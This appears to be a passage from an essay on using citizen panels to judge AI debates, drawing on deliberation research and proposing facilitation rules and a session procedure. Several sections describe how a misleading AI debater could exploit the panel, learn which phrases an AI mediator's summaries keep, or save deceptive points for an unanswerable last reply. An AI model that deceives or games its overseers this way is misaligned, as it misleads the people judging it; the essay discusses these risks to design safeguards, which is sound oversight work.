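On 26 June 2010, nearly 3,000 people in 19 American cities spent a day discussing the federal budget at tables of about ten. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, treated the event as an experiment. The organisers had shuffled the table numbers, so chance determined how liberal or conservative each table was. Each table had a trained moderator who offered no opinions and made sure everyone could speak. Before and after the discussion, participants privately rated six proposals, such as raising taxes on the rich and cutting military spending.

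People's survey answers vary from one hour to the next for no particular reason, and a researcher could mistake that noise for persuasion. Esterling and colleagues therefore treated each person's second answer as a sum:

second answer = first answer (rescaled) + change in left–right outlook + change on this proposal alone + noise

They then examined how the change in outlook depended on the other people at the table. Let H be the average starting position of those people, with conservative positions counting as positive. In simplified form, the expected change is

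aH + dH²

The first term is persuasion, in which people move towards the views around them. If d is positive, the second term is polarization for a conservative, because a conservative table then pushes her further to the right than persuasion alone would. If a is 0.3 and d is 0, going from a table with H = 1 to one with H = 2 doubles her change from 0.3 to 0.6. If d is 0.2 instead, her change nearly triples, from 0.5 to 1.4.

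In the real data, a was large and positive, while d was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero for both liberals and conservatives. People moved towards their table's views, and those who already shared those views didn't move noticeably further than the others. Data from a 2007 event on health care in California gave the same result.

This is good evidence against polarization, but much weaker evidence about the influence of a single member. People at the same table also changed their minds together on individual proposals, in ways that their left–right views didn't explain. Either a good argument that everyone heard or one member who persuaded the others would have that effect.

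Because the final survey was private, Esterling and colleagues doubt that people were merely conforming. They found that participants who called the discussion informative tended to move towards policies that their side usually opposes. But they had no measure of how good the arguments were, so some people may have been swayed by who the speaker was. Since every table had a moderator, the experiment can't show how much the moderators contributed.

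### Forums where nobody was out to win

None of these groups faced anything like a misleading AI debater. Graefe and Armstrong paid their discussion and Delphi groups more for being accurate, so the students had an incentive to help each other. At the budget event, over thirty organisations from left and right had interests to protect, but the organisers used their help to produce factual and balanced reading material.

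Citizens' Initiative Reviews come closer. A panel of citizens studies a measure before a public vote, hears from experts and from advocates on both sides, and then sorts through the claims in facilitated discussions. The advocates want to win, but they haven't practised on thousands of earlier panels, as an AI debater might have in training. So the small figures for polarization and domination come from groups that nobody was trying to exploit, and a debater that adapts to the procedure could undermine it more than chance and ordinary social pressure do.

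### Who checks the facilitator?

A facilitator can also steer the discussion, because she chooses the wording of the question, the order of speakers, what goes into a summary and when to stop. Rowe and Wright cite an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people responded differently to "60 percent will survive" and "40 percent will die", although the two are logically the same. The hospital panel might likewise answer "Should younger patients go first?" differently from "Should older patients wait longer?"

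Delphi gives the facilitator even more power, because everything members learn about each other passes through her. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* warns that her summary of a round can unintentionally push opinion in one direction, and that members may rely too heavily on early results.

Developers can limit the facilitator's power by having her follow a script, state the question in both forms and pass on members' reasons word for word. She shouldn't know which side the developer expects to win. Assigning facilitators to panels at random lets developers catch a biased one. If panels judging the same set of debates favour the first-listed answer 60% of the time under one facilitator and 45% under another, with 100 panels each, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

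An AI mediator could do much of a facilitator's work by collecting what members write, grouping similar reasons and drafting a summary in seconds. PolicyEd mentions AI moderators as one possible way to run such discussions on a larger scale. An AI mediator would treat every panel alike without getting tired, and developers could test it on thousands of invented panels before using it.

But the panel exists to supervise AI systems that people don't yet have grounds to trust, and an AI mediator is another such system. If it comes from the same model as the debaters, it may miss the same errors. Its consistency is also a weakness, because its bias affects every verdict in the same direction, while the different biases of ten human facilitators partly cancel out over many panels. Debaters could then learn in training which phrases its summaries tend to preserve.

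An AI facilitator is safest when it does only clerical work, such as timing turns and passing on members' reasons unedited. A person can check a sample of that work against what the members wrote. If the AI also summarises or suggests compromises, developers need to test it as thoroughly as they test the debaters.

### A short claim and a long answer

Even when every panelist gets equal time, some arguments take longer to make than others. Ines can say in ten seconds that older patients don't finish the treatment. Dev may need two minutes to explain that Ines's patients were on an earlier, harsher dose. If Bo and Carla repeat Ines's claim during their own turns, the panel hears it three times and the correction once, even though everyone had three minutes.

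A moderator can divide the discussion time by claim. She writes each claim on a board once, however many members make it, with the best reply next to it. Before moving on, she asks a member who accepts the claim to explain the reply in their own words. The board keeps the reply in view, and the explanation shows whether that member understood it.

The remedy also requires the moderator to judge when two members are making the same point, so members should be able to insist on a separate entry. The board can't help if nobody on the panel knows the answer to the claim. Dev, for example, might never have heard about the change of dose.

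### Sending new claims back to the debaters

The debaters have left by the time the panel talks, so neither can answer what Ines adds, even if they know about it. A panel could fix this by sending new claims back to both debaters for a short answer before the vote. Nobody appears to have tested this proposal with a panel.

In one possible procedure, any member can flag a claim that neither debater made and that could affect someone's vote. The facilitator writes the claim down in one plain sentence, and the member who made it confirms the wording. Both debaters receive the sentence at the same time, without learning who raised it or how the panel is leaning. Each writes up to 100 words, sees the other's answer, and replies in up to 50 words. The panel reads all of this before voting.

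Parts of the idea have precedents. Deliberative Polls alternate group discussion with questions to experts. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, judges could question the debaters between rounds, but they decided alone, so no claims arose from discussion among them.

One objection is that the exchange tells the debaters what the panel cares about. A debater that learns of the worry about side effects can tailor its answer to whoever has it. Keeping answers short and withholding names limit this advantage, and the rival gets the same information. A debater might still save a misleading point for its final 50 words, which nobody can answer. The rules could forbid new evidence in that last reply and let the panel disregard any that appears.

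The debaters may also be unable to help. They have no information about Ines's old ward and can only report published evidence about such patients. If neither has any, the panel should hear that too, so that Bo knows he is relying on one person's memory. If Ines's point is that a young person's lost years matter more than an old person's wait, the debaters can argue about it but can't check it.

Developers would need to limit the number of claims, perhaps to three, or a long discussion could turn into a second debate. Members could choose which claims to check by private vote, so that Ines doesn't make that choice for them.

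### One session from start to finish

These pieces fit into a session of about two hours. The lengths are guesses, and a long or technical transcript would need more reading time.

1. **Reading (40 minutes).** Five people chosen by lot read the transcript alone. They don't introduce themselves or mention their jobs.
2. **First private ballot (10 minutes).** Each member types a verdict, her main reason and the passage it rests on, under a random code. The count stays sealed.
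3. **Sharing reasons (5 minutes).** Everyone reads the full set of reasons, unedited and without names or verdicts.
4. **Equal turns (15 minutes).** Members speak for three minutes each in random order. They discuss reasons and don't say how they voted.
5. **Open discussion (20 minutes).** The facilitator lists each claim once, asks for the best objection to it and calls on people who have said little. Members flag new claims.
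6. **Answers from the debaters (15 minutes).** Both debaters respond to up to three new claims while the panel takes a break.
7. **Final ballot (15 minutes).** Members read the answers in silence, without further discussion, then type a second verdict and reason under the same codes. The majority decides.

Each verdict takes twelve hours of people's time, including the facilitator's. A developer could use this process for a sample of debates and might train a model to predict the verdicts for the rest.

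Suppose the misleading debater has won Ines over, and she and Ana favour the policy of putting younger patients first. The policy loses the sealed first ballot 2–3. During the open discussion, Ines says that older patients on her ward often gave up the treatment, and Bo says this would change his mind if it were generally true. The claim goes to the debaters. One cites a study in which a third of older patients stopped early. The other points out that those patients took a dose that hospitals no longer use, and the first can't dispute this. Bo keeps his original vote, and the policy fails 2–3. If the study had used the current dose, Bo might have switched, and the policy would then have passed 3–2. His typed reason would have shown which claim changed his vote.
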